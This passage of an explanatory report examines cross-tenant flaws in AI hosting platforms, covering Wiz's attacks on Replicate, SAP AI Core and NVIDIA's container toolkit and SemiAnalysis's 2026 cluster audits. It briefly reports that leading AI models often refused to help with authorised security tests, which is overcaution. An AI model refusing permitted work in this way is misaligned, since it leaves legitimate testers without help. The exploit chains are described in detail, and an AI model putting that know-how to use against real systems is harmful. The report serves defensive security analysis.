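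Hugging Face's registry was one of five case studies in Ben-Sasson's *Push-Pull-Pwn* (2026), alongside Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud, Azure and SAP. According to the talk's abstract, a provider's production systems, test systems and developers' computers may all fetch images from one registry, so a poisoned image can reach the provider as well as its customers. Black Hat Asia's *Lost in Normalization* (2026) summarises a similar attack on a Microsoft service for running containers on GPUs. Starting from one container, the researchers gained write access to a production registry that the service itself used. Microsoft retired the service shortly after they reported the flaws.

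### Did Wiz reach other customers' models?

Wiz's April 2024 account reports that the researchers acted as a node, listed the cluster's pods and read the secrets associated with their own pod. It describes access to other customers' models only as something Wiz "could" do, and mentions that secrets in shared environments often lead to cross-tenant access. Such access is a reasonable inference, but Wiz does not report achieving it.

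Wiz is more direct about the registry, stating as fact that it was possible to read and overwrite all the images, but it doesn't say which images it tried this on. It doesn't report replacing another customer's image, which would have gone well beyond responsible research. It is also unclear how many customers were affected, because the April account says the registry served "more of" Hugging Face's customers, while Wiz's own incident database says it served all of them.

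The database entry also makes a stronger claim about the first path, stating that the researchers gained access to other customers' models, applications and datasets, although its opening summary says only that a malicious model "could have" gained such access. *Isolation or Hallucination?* (Ben-Sasson and Tzadik, 2024), the abstract of a Black Hat talk that August, claims access to private models, weights, datasets and prompts, but for several providers taken together. Ben-Sasson told a reporter, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), but that figure covers Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP with no breakdown. The article does say that the researchers were able to reach sensitive customer data in all three cases.

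These later claims may well be true, since the researchers know what they opened and had good reasons to leave details out of a first public account. But the steps Wiz published end at the secrets and don't show a way from there to another customer's model. Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved every issue related to the exploit, but did not say whether Wiz had seen customers' models. The evidence for a cross-tenant break at Hugging Face is therefore strongest for the registry, where the permission to overwrite other customers' images was itself the flaw.

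## Replicate, 2024: reading and changing other customers' prompts through a shared queue

Wiz's researchers used a workload in one Replicate customer account to read and change a request that belonged to another. They had not reported going that far at Hugging Face. Wiz told Replicate about the flaw in January 2024 and published its findings in May.

### A Cog model is the customer's own program

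Cog is Replicate's open-source tool for packaging a model as a container. According to the tool's public description, *Cog*, a developer writes a configuration file listing the software the model needs, and a Python file with two main functions. One loads the model into memory, and the other runs on each request. Cog adds a small web server and produces a container image, which the developer can run anywhere or upload to Replicate.

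Replicate then starts the image and sends it requests, so the developer's code runs on Replicate's machines as a normal part of the service. At Hugging Face, Wiz had put its code in a pickle file, but a Cog developer can write such code in ordinary Python. The web server is not a reliable safeguard, because the developer builds the image and can change anything in it.

Wiz built a hostile Cog image, uploaded it and used Replicate's normal interface to make it run commands. The Hacker News reported that two of the researchers, Shir Tamari and Sagi Tzadik, suspected that other organisations also run models from untrusted sources without treating them as code.

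The commands ran as root, Linux's administrator account, but only inside Wiz's own container. The container was in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster in Google's cloud, and two of Replicate's precautions worked. The pod did not run in *privileged* mode, which gives a container almost full access to its host machine, so Wiz could not easily escape to that machine. The pod also had no Kubernetes service identity, so unlike at Hugging Face, the researchers had no credentials for the cluster's control plane and could not communicate with it.

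### The shared network inside a pod

Containers in the same pod share a network, so they can contact each other as if they were programs on one computer, but each has its own view of files and running programs.

Wiz noticed the sharing when it listed the pod's network connections. One connection was already open, but Wiz's container could not see the program using it. The researchers concluded that the program was running in another container in the same pod.

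Wiz doesn't say what the neighbour was for. A later engineering document, *Request Lifecycle Management*, compares Replicate's design with that of Workers AI, the model service of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Replicate is joining Cloudflare, according to Cloudflare's blog. The document describes a platform component called the director, which takes requests from a queue, checks that the customer is allowed to run them, passes them to the Cog web server and reports the results. The neighbour in Wiz's pod probably did a similar job in early 2024.

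Sharing a network is sensible when one team writes all the containers in a pod and trusts them equally, but Replicate had put its own software in the same pod as a customer's model. Kubernetes network rules apply to whole pods, so a rule that let Replicate's software contact the queue also let the customer's model contact it. According to Wiz, which had built a training exercise around this pattern, it is quite common and development teams often don't know about it.

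Wiz's researchers could tell from the shared network that the connection existed, but they needed extra permissions to see what passed over it. Linux divides the administrator's powers into *capabilities*, and root inside a container has only the ones the platform grants. Wiz's container had one for reading and creating raw network packets and another for changing network settings. A program that only answers prompts normally needs neither, although Docker, the most familiar container software, grants the first by default but not the second.

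### Using a connection that was already logged in

Wiz captured the neighbour's traffic and could read it because Replicate had not encrypted it. The connection led to Redis, a program that keeps data in memory so other programs can fetch it quickly. Replicate was using it to queue customers' requests. Such a queue can hold requests during a sudden surge or while other parts of the system restart.

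The researchers first tried to open their own connection to Redis. The server responded but required a password, which they could not find anywhere in their pod. Older versions of Cog could take requests directly from Redis, according to a copy of the tool's documentation on Mintlify. That setup would normally put the queue's login inside the customer's container, but Replicate had avoided this weakness in the pod Wiz tested.

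But Redis checks the password only once, when a connection opens. After that, it treats everything that arrives over the connection as coming from the program that logged in. The receiving machine recognises the next piece of data using TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order. A packet with the right addresses and the next number in the sequence looks genuine.

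Wiz's researchers could see the traffic, so they could read those numbers instead of guessing them. They forged packets that looked like the next ones from the neighbour, and Redis accepted them and ran the commands they contained.

Even without this trick, an attacker could have captured the password by waiting for the neighbour to log in again, because the neighbour would have sent it unencrypted. Wiz doesn't report trying this.

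### Redirecting one request

After exploring Redis through the borrowed connection, Wiz concluded that Redis held requests and responses from many customers. To prove cross-tenant access without touching other customers' data, the researchers used a request from their own second account.

Wiz could not edit a queued request directly because the queue used a Redis feature that lets programs add entries but not change existing ones. Instead, Wiz had Redis run a short program that removed the request, changed its address for status updates to a server Wiz controlled, and added the altered request to the queue. The program did not change the prompt or the choice of model.

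The researchers worried that the machine processing the request would be unable to contact their pod, so they put the receiving server on the public internet and relayed its traffic back to the pod. The server received the prompt in one message and the model's answer in another. Wiz also showed that the server could alter the answer.

*Request Lifecycle Management* describes a later design that may explain how receiving a status update could let someone change an answer. In that design, the director sends its updates to Replicate's own interface, which delivers the result to the customer. If the 2024 system worked the same way, Wiz had put its server between the model and that interface, so an altered answer would have reached the customer through Replicate's normal service.

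### How much the test proved

The test is good evidence of a cross-tenant break, because none of the published steps depended on Wiz owning both accounts.

It is less clear how many customers one hostile container could have affected. Wiz says all of them, but in Replicate's later design each cluster has its own Redis system. If that was already true in January 2024, an attacker in one cluster would have reached only the requests handled there and would have needed containers in other clusters to reach the rest. The later design also gives each deployed model its own stream of requests, but separate streams don't isolate customers if one login gives access to all of them. Since October 2024, Replicate has spread each customer's requests over a subset of queues, but this is mainly to keep one customer's large batch from delaying everyone else's and is not a security boundary.

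Wiz also says an attacker could have queried customers' private models. That seems plausible for someone able to add requests to the queue, but the researchers don't report doing it. The answers might reveal something about a model's training data, but querying a model doesn't copy its weights, and none of the steps Wiz published led to a weight file. The Hacker News blurred the difference between querying and copying when it wrote that the flaw could have given attackers "access to proprietary AI models".

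Those steps also do not show that the researchers opened another customer's prompts. Wiz wrote in May that "no customer data was compromised". TechTarget later reported access to sensitive customer data. The two statements are compatible if TechTarget meant what the researchers' access allowed, or if Wiz did not count its own authorised research as a compromise. Neither publication makes clear which explanation is correct.

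### Why no container escape was needed

In the same article, Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak argued that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. There is good evidence for that view, including a later container escape on Replicate, described in Ben Sasson's 2025 talk, that led to the password for a central Redis queue. But in the 2024 attack, Wiz's code reached the shared queue over the network without leaving its container.

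Stronger isolation around the pod would therefore have made no difference. Even if Replicate had run every pod in its own virtual machine, which has a separate operating system kernel and is much harder to escape, the customer's model and Replicate's software would still have shared a network and an open connection to Redis inside that machine. To protect other tenants, Replicate would have had to isolate those two containers from each other.

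The Hugging Face registry had a similar weakness, since a customer's build could contact a store that held other customers' images. Both cases show why providers have to check which shared services a tenant's code can contact and what it can do with them, even if they are confident that nobody can break out.

### Where a single change would have stopped the attack

Wiz's attack, as published, depended on several separate conditions, and removing any one of them would have stopped it. Some of these fixes would have left more exposed than others.

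| Step | Change that would have stopped it | What a hostile customer could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Run code in the model's container | Accept only weights and run them with Replicate's own code | Look for flaws in that code |
| Find the neighbour's connection | Put Replicate's software in a separate pod | Run code and contact anything its own pod's network rules allowed |
| Read and forge network packets | Remove the two network capabilities | See that the connection existed |
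| Send commands without the password | Encrypt the connection to Redis | Interrupt the connection |
| Reach another customer's request | Give each model a Redis login that covers only its own requests | Tamper with requests to its own model |
| Redirect the answer | Let the platform send updates only to approved addresses | Read or delete requests in the queue |

The first change would have ended much of Replicate's business. Removing the network capabilities would have been the easiest, since few models need them. Encryption would have prevented both reading and forging, because an attacker without the connection's secret key could neither decrypt packets nor create ones the receiver would accept. The neighbour would also have had to verify that it was connected to the real Redis server. Otherwise, an attacker who could change the pod's network settings might have diverted a new connection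 to a fake server and collected the password.

Replicate encrypted all its internal traffic and removed network privileges from model containers within 24 hours, according to a summary of the company's own post, Nick Stenning's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. The post also reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Limiting each login would have taken more work but protected customers against more kinds of attack. Redis can restrict a login to particular data and commands, so Replicate could have given the software beside each model access only to that model's requests. An attacker who stole the password or hijacked the connection would then have gained little. A model's author can usually see the prompts sent to it anyway, because the author's code has to process them.

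Another option is to send work to the customer's pod so that it doesn't need access to the queue. In Replicate's later design, the director still fetches work from Redis. In Workers AI, a separate server chooses an available GPU container and sends it the request. The drawback is that Workers AI holds requests briefly in memory rather than in a lasting queue, and when there is no room left, the customer gets an error and has to try again.

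## SAP AI Core, 2024: past the network filter to control of the cluster

SAP, a German business software company, runs AI Core for customers who train models on data they keep in SAP's databases or in other companies' clouds. A training job needs keys to fetch that data, so customers store their keys on the platform. Wiz's researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could get these keys. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published on 17 July 2024, describes five flaws that let the researchers start with a training job and gain administrator rights over AI Core's Kubernetes cluster, further than they reported getting at Hugging Face or Replicate.

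Wiz's researchers started with an ordinary customer account and basic permissions. AI Core let customers submit a workflow file, which lists the steps of a job and the settings for the pod that will run it. SAP's systems created the pod and ran Wiz's code there, as they would for any customer. But the code had very little network access, so the researchers could not search for other systems.

### How a user number defeated the network filter

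SAP enforced that limit with Istio, open-source software that manages traffic between programs in a Kubernetes cluster. In each pod, Istio runs a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, in its own container beside the application. It also changes the pod's network rules so that the kernel redirects the application's outgoing connections to the proxy, which can forward or refuse them.

Istio exempts the proxy's own outgoing connections from the redirect, which would otherwise send them back to the proxy in an endless loop. According to Istio's *Understanding IPTables snapshot*, a page on the project's developer wiki, the kernel identifies the proxy's traffic by its user ID. Linux gives every running program a user ID to record whose permissions it has, and the proxy's is 1337. The kernel lets connections from user 1337 straight out and redirects the application's.

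This works only if no application runs as user 1337, and AI Core let customers choose their user number. SAP's *admission controller*, which checks each new pod's settings before Kubernetes accepts them, refused root and the other obviously dangerous options Wiz tried, but it allowed every other user number. The researchers chose 1337, and the filter no longer applied to their training job.

Istio was working as designed. Its *Application Requirements* reserves user 1337 for the proxy, and its *Security Best Practices* describes a "minimal security boundary" between an application and the proxy beside it. A pod may be able to bypass its own proxy but not another pod's, so a rule about who may contact a service is reliable only if it is enforced at the service's end of the connection. SAP was relying on enforcement at the customer's end.

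The weakness was public before Wiz used it. In a security audit of Istio, NCC Group (2020) listed a weak trust boundary between the two containers, though only as an "informational" finding. In August 2023, five months before Wiz reported to SAP, Pulse Security's *Istio egress bypass* described the same exemption for user 1337. Istio's maintainers replied that the software was "working as expected and documented". Pulse Security's attack relied on root access inside the pod, which SAP had denied its customers. Wiz didn't need root because the platform let customers set the user number.

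SAP could have blocked this route by refusing user ID 1337 as well. Tetrate, which sells Istio products, recommends this in *Securing Istio*, its response to Wiz's report, but also lists several other ways to get around the proxy. Kubernetes network policies are a stronger defence because they don't depend on the proxy inside the customer's pod. Istio also has a newer mode that runs the proxy on the node instead of in the pod. According to Istio's *Security Model*, a compromised application cannot control the proxy there.

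### Looking inside the proxy's container

The admission controller did not block a second setting, which lets containers in the same pod see each other's running programs, so Wiz's researchers could request it on AI Core. At Replicate, they had been able to see a neighbouring container's connection but not the program using it.

The setting is meant for troubleshooting and for containers that work together. According to Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*, it also exposes the other containers' files and any passwords passed to their programs at startup. Only ordinary file permissions protect them, and those depend largely on which user ID a process runs under. A job running as the proxy's user could probably read the proxy's files and passwords, although Wiz doesn't say whether the researchers needed to run as that user.

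Wiz's researchers found an access token for Istiod, the central server that configures Istio's proxies, in the proxy's configuration. Istiod can usually read the cluster's secrets and issue the certificates that programs use to prove their identity, so the Istio project considers it about as sensitive as Kubernetes' own central server. A token for Istiod does not necessarily give control of it, and Wiz reports using the token only to read configurations. The researchers learned more from these about the internal network, which they could now scan freely.

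### The log server and the file shares

The second flaw involved Loki, a program that stores logs, the records software keeps of its own activity. SAP's Loki server gave the researchers its full configuration on request, including the keys it used for Amazon's S3 storage service. Those keys gave access to a large collection of logs from AI Core's own services and from customers' pods. SAP said the logs from its services weren't sensitive. The customers' logs are harder to judge, because a training program can print almost anything, including samples of its data.

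Loki has no login system. According to the *Authentication* page of Grafana's documentation, operators are expected to put a separate proxy in front of Loki to check who is making each request. Evidently, no such proxy checked Wiz's request.

The third flaw exposed customers' files directly. On the internal network, the researchers found six shares on Elastic File System (EFS), Amazon's shared file storage service. The shares held code and training datasets, sorted by customer ID, and anyone who could reach them could view or edit the files without a password. As AWS's *Using IAM to control access to file systems* explains, EFS gives full access to any anonymous client that can connect, unless the owner sets a stricter policy.

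If the clinic had trained its letter summariser on AI Core, its patients' letters might have been in one of those folders. Another customer could have copied them, or altered them so that the next version of the model learned to leave out a drug allergy. Wiz published part of the file list from two of the shares and says the researchers could access the contents freely, but doesn't report changing anything. This is the clearest cross-tenant access in the case, because the researchers saw other customers' folders and needed to pass no further check to reach the files.

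### Tiller, the installer that took orders from anyone

The last two flaws involved Tiller, the server component of Helm 2, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. An administrator sends Tiller a package, and Tiller creates the pods and other resources the package describes. By default, according to Helm's security guide, any process in the cluster can send Tiller requests without authenticating. Tiller carries them out with its own permissions, not the sender's, and those are often broad because an installation can involve changes across the cluster.

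The fourth flaw was that a query to Tiller returned credentials for SAP's internal image registry and for its Artifactory server, which stores software builds. Tiller keeps records of what it has installed, so the credentials were probably among the saved settings. They gave both read and write access, so an attacker could have planted altered images for SAP's machines to run, much as at Hugging Face.

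The fifth flaw was that Tiller also accepted installations. The researchers wrote a package that would create a pod with full administrator rights and sent it to Tiller, which installed it. This gave their code every permission in the cluster without a container escape.

Tiller was part of Helm 2, which stopped receiving even security patches on 13 November 2020, according to *Helm 2 and the Charts Project Are Now Unsupported* (Butcher, 2020). Its replacement, Helm 3, has no Tiller and uses the permissions of whoever runs it. Other companies were also slow to switch. Code Engineered's *Please Stop Using Helm v2 With Tiller*, written in response to Wiz's report, found that people were still downloading Tiller tens of thousands of times a week.

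A fully patched Tiller with the default settings would also have accepted Wiz's package, so Tiller's age was not the main problem. Helm's developers had chosen permissive defaults so that newcomers could start quickly, and later acknowledged that these could give users permissions they weren't supposed to have. The security guide for Helm 2 strongly recommended stricter settings for clusters shared by many people. SAP could have made callers present a certificate and given Tiller narrower permissions. It could also have run Tiller on an administrator's computer, leaving no server in the cluster for customers' pods to contact.

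### Customers' keys to other services

As administrators, the researchers could read any secret in the cluster. Encrypting the secrets on disk would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts them before answering an authorised request. It has to do this because a training job can't use an encrypted password.

Wiz's own AI Core account held credentials for training data in AWS, a data store in HANA (SAP's database product), and Docker Hub, where the researchers kept their container images. They queried for these secrets and received all three in plain text. Wiz says the same rights would have let them view other customers' secrets, which is a safe inference because a cluster administrator can read every customer's secrets.

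The query also returned SAP's own key to its images in Google's container registry. The researchers confirmed that the key gave read and write access, so an attacker could have tampered with SAP's software in a second registry, outside the cluster.

Stolen customer keys would have extended the damage beyond AI Core. An attacker who had copied the clinic's AWS key could have used it from any computer, unless the clinic had restricted where it worked, and Amazon would have seen the requests as the clinic's own. The key would have stayed valid even after the cluster was repaired, until somebody cancelled or replaced it.

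The clinic's exposure would have depended on the key's permissions. A key limited to one folder of training letters would have exposed that folder, while a key with broad permissions might have exposed everything the clinic kept at Amazon. Customers can reduce this risk by giving a platform a key with only the permissions the job needs, but they can't eliminate it, because a training job needs access to its data.

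### What the researchers opened and what they inferred

Wiz's summary says the researchers gained access to customers' credentials for "AWS, Azure, SAP HANA Cloud, and more", but its step-by-step account describes them reading only their own customer credentials, none of which was for Azure. Either the researchers saw other customers' secrets and Wiz left that out of the detailed account, or the summary lists the credentials their permissions let them read. The second explanation fits the rest of the account better.

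The account also says only that an attacker could have stolen models from other customers' pods, manipulated the models' answers and poisoned SAP's images. Some press coverage missed this. Kovacs, in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*, wrote that the researchers "managed to read and modify" images. Wiz says its access allowed that but does not report modifying any image.

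As with Replicate, Wiz's statement that no customer data was compromised is hard to reconcile with TechTarget's report. In SAP's case, the researchers listed folders on the file shares that belonged to other customers, which at least partly supports TechTarget's version. SAP's public acknowledgement is an entry in a list of researchers it thanks, so the technical details come almost entirely from Wiz.

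### Was the filter the only barrier?

Wiz concluded that Istio had been its main obstacle, and that several internal services behind it required no further authentication. This is right for the route to administrator rights, since once past Istio the researchers needed only to find Tiller and send it a package. They did not need the log server's keys, the file shares or the registry passwords. They probably did not need the Istiod token either, because a network scan could have found Tiller at its standard address.

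The admission controller stopped the researchers from running as root, but its rules let them use the proxy's user ID. The network filter worked only as long as the controller blocked that ID, so this single gap defeated both barriers.

Wiz also argued that better-protected internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident. That would have required SAP to protect all of them. If SAP had secured Tiller but left the file shares open, the researchers could not have taken over the cluster this way, but they could still have read other customers' training data. Adding a password to the shares would have helped little if every customer's job used the same one. Each job needed credentials that opened only its own customer's folder.

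Repairing only the filter would have been risky, because anyone who found another way past it could have reached the same open services. Wiz did get around SAP's first fix within two weeks, using two new flaws.

Wiz says the root cause was that attackers could run malicious models and training procedures. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research company Forrester, accepted the findings but said most of the problems came from configuration and infrastructure, and could put data at risk in any kind of cloud service (Schuman, 2024, *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI*). Pollard thought better isolation and configuration would have prevented them.

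Pollard's description fits the five flaws better. None of them depended on anything specific to AI models, and AI Core exists to run customers' code, so SAP could not have removed that "cause" without closing the service. Wiz is more persuasive about Kubernetes, which makes it easy to connect a provider's own systems to customers' pods through shared networks and identities. Tiller, for example, was one of SAP's tools for running the platform, but a customer's training job could send it commands.

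AI training made these ordinary mistakes more dangerous because every AI Core customer could start a job on the same network as the unprotected installer, in a cluster that held other customers' keys.

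## Tests repeated across many providers: a common GPU flaw and a 2026 survey of AI clouds

The flaws at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP came from how each company had set up its own platform, so they reveal little about other providers. Two later projects looked at many providers. Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA software that most GPU platforms run, and tried it on one provider after another. In 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and data centres, examined clusters at 25 providers for publicly known faults.

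### A check that came too early

A container can't use a GPU on its own because the *driver*, the software that operates the GPU, belongs to the host machine. When a container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the GPU and some of the driver's files available inside it. On Kubernetes clusters, a companion product called GPU Operator installs the toolkit on the GPU nodes.

Wiz's researchers had noticed that customers of AI platforms often share a physical GPU, and they first wondered whether one customer could read another's data through it. They set that question aside after seeing how much the toolkit did on the host with files that came from a customer. The toolkit does this work before the restrictions on a running container take effect, as Wiz explained in a later post, so a mistake at that stage can expose the host directly.

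The mistake concerned *mounting*, which makes a file or folder appear at a second location. To support older software, the toolkit searched one folder of the customer's image for driver files and mounted each one at a standard place in the same container. It first listed the paths to these files and checked that they all led somewhere inside the container. It then mounted the files one at a time without checking the paths again.

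But each mount can change where the remaining paths lead. Wiz built an image in which the first mount replaced the contents of the folder that the toolkit would read next. The second path led to a harmless file when the toolkit checked it, but after the first mount it led to a link to the root of the host's file system. The toolkit mounted that, and all the host's files appeared inside the container. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

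At first, Wiz could only read the host's files, which was already serious because they can include passwords. But the host's container software also accepts instructions through a *socket*, a connection point that looks like a file and still works in a read-only folder. The researchers could use it to start a new container with full access to the host.

Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. NVIDIA's security team then found that the fix was incomplete, so Wiz held back the technical details until a second fix was ready in 2025.

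### One escape, three outcomes

Wiz also tried the escape on commercial platforms, using an ordinary customer's workload, while the flaw was still new. According to the abstract of Ben Sasson's Black Hat talk, the researchers tested "all major AI platforms" and found every one susceptible. An earlier talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), covers three of them: Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. An online summary of that talk's recording puts the total at more than ten. Without a list of the others, nobody outside Wiz can judge which platforms "all" covers. "Susceptible" means only that the escape worked, and according to the abstract, the researchers proved access to other customers' data in "some cases".

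On Replicate, the researchers again uploaded a hostile Cog model, but this time it gave them access to the host's files. They first searched the part of Linux that lists running programs and their settings. According to Ben-Sasson and Riancho's Black Hat slides, the researchers found the password for the central Redis queue there, after failing to find it from inside their pod in the earlier attack. The slides list the potential impact as reading and interfering with prompts and predictions for both public and private models.

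The fixes Replicate made after the first attack don't help against someone who can read the password on the host, where Replicate's own software needs it. A separate login for each model, limited to that model's requests, would have helped, because an intruder on the node could then have collected only the logins for the models running there.

Replicate apparently had some success in detecting the intrusion. Ben-Sasson and Riancho describe one of the three cases as lateral movement that alerted the provider's security staff. The summary of the recording identifies that provider as Replicate and describes the data exposure there as limited.

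The result was worse at Paperspace, a GPU service owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean. After escaping to the node, the researchers found Kubernetes credentials in its files. They used these to list the cluster's nodes, which produced 727 lines of output, one of them probably a heading. They also looked up a pod and read the secret containing its registry login.

These two results don't prove control of the cluster. An ordinary node identity, like the one Wiz obtained at Hugging Face, could have produced both by default at the time. The pod on the slide was also running an image from Riancho's own account, so the secret was probably the researchers' own. Ben-Sasson and Riancho make stronger claims in the rest of the talk, where they call the credentials "strong" and show them leading to customers' secrets, source code and models. The earlier abstract describes one of the three cases as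 a "complete service takeover". That is probably accurate, but the published evidence for it is weaker than for SAP, where Wiz described installing a pod with administrator rights.

On Azure, the same escape had a minor impact, and the summary of the recording reports no access to other tenants. SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), an abstract from a Canadian security conference, attributes the different outcomes to the design of each service rather than the flaw. All three providers had the same flaw in the same component, and the damage depended on what an intruder could find and reach from the node.

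Azure did well in the test, which used Azure Container Instances, but researchers later reached a production registry from the GPU version of that service. According to Black Hat Asia, they began with a misconfiguration that exposed the image of an internal component, then found two new flaws in the component's code. These flaws let them steal other tenants' credentials for private container registries.

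### NVIDIAScape, and how many systems it affected

The second major flaw Wiz found in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, was much simpler. Its researchers demonstrated it in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published its advisory on 15 July, and Wiz published the details two days later, calling the flaw NVIDIAScape.

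When a container is about to start, the toolkit has the host run a small, highly privileged program called a *hook* to prepare the container for GPU use. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook took some of its settings from the customer's image, and these could include a standard Linux setting that makes a program load an extra file of code when it starts. The hook also ran with the container's files as its working folder, so the image could supply that file too. With a three-line build file, a customer could therefore run code as root on the host before the container started.

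The Hacker News (2025) lists severity scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, for all three of the toolkit's flaws, including the one left by the incomplete fix.

| Flaw | Severity | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Those with only the first fix | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |

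An installation's exposure to each flaw depended partly on whether it used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing GPUs and other devices to container software. Installations that used CDI were safe from the first flaw, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024). By contrast, toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape only if they used CDI. GPU Operator also needed an update. The Hacker News gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version, but Wiz's post lists that version as affected.

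Wiz estimated that the first flaw was present in over 35% of cloud environments, and The Hacker News quotes a Wiz estimate of 37% for NVIDIAScape. Both figures cover all cloud environments, most of which belong to companies that run their own software. An environment with the vulnerable toolkit is at risk only if someone can get a hostile image to run there.

Ashur and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the NVIDIAScape (CVE‑2025‑23266) Container Toolkit Vulnerability*, told customers of the security company Upwind that their AI workloads were "most likely safe". They pointed out that an attacker must first be able to run a container on a GPU node with the toolkit installed, and that in managed Kubernetes services whose nodes are virtual machines, the attacker stays inside the virtual machine.

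Both points are fair for an ordinary company. But a hosted platform lets any customer run a container on a GPU node, so an attacker meets the first condition by opening an account. A virtual machine protects tenants from each other only if each tenant has its own. If several customers' pods run on one virtual machine, an attacker who escapes a container to that node can reach all of them.

None of these accounts links either flaw to a real attack. According to GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of NVIDIAScape on 18 July 2025, only a day after Wiz published the details.

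### How SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters

SemiAnalysis tested how well providers dealt with faults they could have known about, whereas Wiz measured how much damage a flaw could do when no provider knew about it. Nanos and colleagues ran the SemiAnalysis tests from April to July 2026 for the third edition of ClusterMAX, the company's rating of GPU clouds. The previous edition, in November 2025, rated 84 providers, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*.

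The testers first compared installed software with the oldest versions listed as safe in security bulletins, then gradually moved on to full audits. They also interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the design that a tenant can't see.

The testers built working demonstrations of some faults. They wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight AI models, because the leading closed models often refused to help even with authorised tests. Some of the programs didn't work as intended, so the testers had another model check them against a fixed set of criteria.

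Some of the public descriptions the testers worked from were more than three years old. The testers looked only for known faults, so their findings are a minimum. A cluster could pass every check and still have an undiscovered flaw like the ones Wiz found.

The clusters may not have been typical. Providers chose which ones to supply and had good reason to pick their best, which would make the results look too good. But one provider blamed a missing security key on its rush to hand over the machines, so that cluster may have been worse than what its customers get. The report also describes most faults only as affecting "multiple" providers or "at least one" host, so readers can't work out what share of the 25 had a given problem.

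The report names Azure for an outdated NVIDIA driver but leaves nearly all the other providers anonymous, so a customer can't use it to check on a supplier. SemiAnalysis sells research, and the report promotes its free auditing tool. The first edition of the rating, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), stated that no client's payments were related to the ratings. The anonymity is the more important limitation, because outsiders can't repeat the tests on providers they can't identify.

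The testers sent all the providers their results before publication and gave them 90 days to make repairs. When some providers were slow or hostile, the testers told those providers' customers and investors. Nanos and colleagues say they either verified each fix themselves or received written confirmation from the provider, which is weaker evidence.

### Management networks and network cards

A data-centre server usually contains a second, smaller computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely, even when its main operating system has failed. These small computers have their own management network, which tenants should never be able to reach. Some providers had left this network open to tenants, and the testers could see information about other tenants on it.

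NVIDIA's BlueField network cards have their own processor, memory and operating system. Providers use them to run firewalls and to keep tenants' networks apart, but this protects tenants from one another only if no tenant can tamper with the card.

By default, a BlueField card trusts the administrator of the server it sits in. That suits a company that owns its servers, but a GPU cloud often rents out whole servers and gives the tenant administrator rights. The card then trusts the tenant it is supposed to restrain. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that closes the connection between the tenant and the card.

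When they published, the testers had checked only a handful of providers for the open connection and had found it on at least one host. They don't report using it to take over a card. If an attacker took one over, reinstalling the server for the next tenant would not remove the attacker's changes, because the card keeps its software in its own storage. The provider would have to reinstall the card's software too.

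### InfiniBand keys and storage

Large training jobs run on many servers that exchange results over a fast private network. Many clusters use InfiniBand networks, which separate customers with *partition keys*. Two devices can communicate only if they belong to the same partition.

One provider had created a new partition for the testers' cluster but left the default partition active. Using a standard diagnostic tool, the testers saw 532 hostnames and other endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers. They stopped there and told the provider to remove the default partition and change the key that protects the network's central records.

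A second provider had correctly put the testers' four servers in a private partition, but had also made them full members of the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. The testers could see 80 nodes, but a basic connection test between their own four failed. The provider had also not set the key that prevents a stray machine from changing the network's configuration, an omission it blamed on haste.

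In both cases the testers saw names but no data. The names can still reveal who a provider's customers are, and they give an attacker a list of targets. Membership of a shared partition may also let an attacker do more than look, but the testers didn't test this.

At least one of these findings seems to be older than the 2026 tests. A sentence about visible endpoints came from a test in November 2025, and Nanos and colleagues write that a provider's marketing team asked them twice to remove or soften it. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date. The provider said it had fixed the keys by the end of 2025.

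Nanos and colleagues also report that some storage servers didn't properly enforce permissions on customers' volumes, and that some providers had left the network beneath the storage system open to tenants. They list both as ways to see information about other tenants, but don't describe a particular case or say whether they were able to open files.

### A dashboard that hid data without protecting it

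One provider gave its customers a dashboard showing how their machines were performing. The testers' dashboard showed their own four machines and one that belonged to someone else.

After the provider corrected the page, the testers found that it logged in to its database with a key that could read every tenant's records. The page was built with Grafana, a charting tool, and took its figures from Prometheus, a database of measurements. Only the page's settings limited what each customer saw, so anyone who took the key and queried Prometheus directly could see all the records.

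The testers did so and found the records of banks, telecoms companies, research institutes and a national intelligence agency. The records showed GPU use, project names, storage use and the number of requests to customers' models. They also covered the provider's firewalls and, where a customer resold GPUs, that reseller's own customers. The records did not expose prompts or model weights, but an intelligence agency would presumably not want another tenant to know its project names or when its machines were busy.

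Correcting the dashboard's first mistake had not fixed the underlying fault. The provider needed keys that the database restricted to one tenant, much as Replicate needed restricted logins for its queue.

### Container escapes a year after the fix

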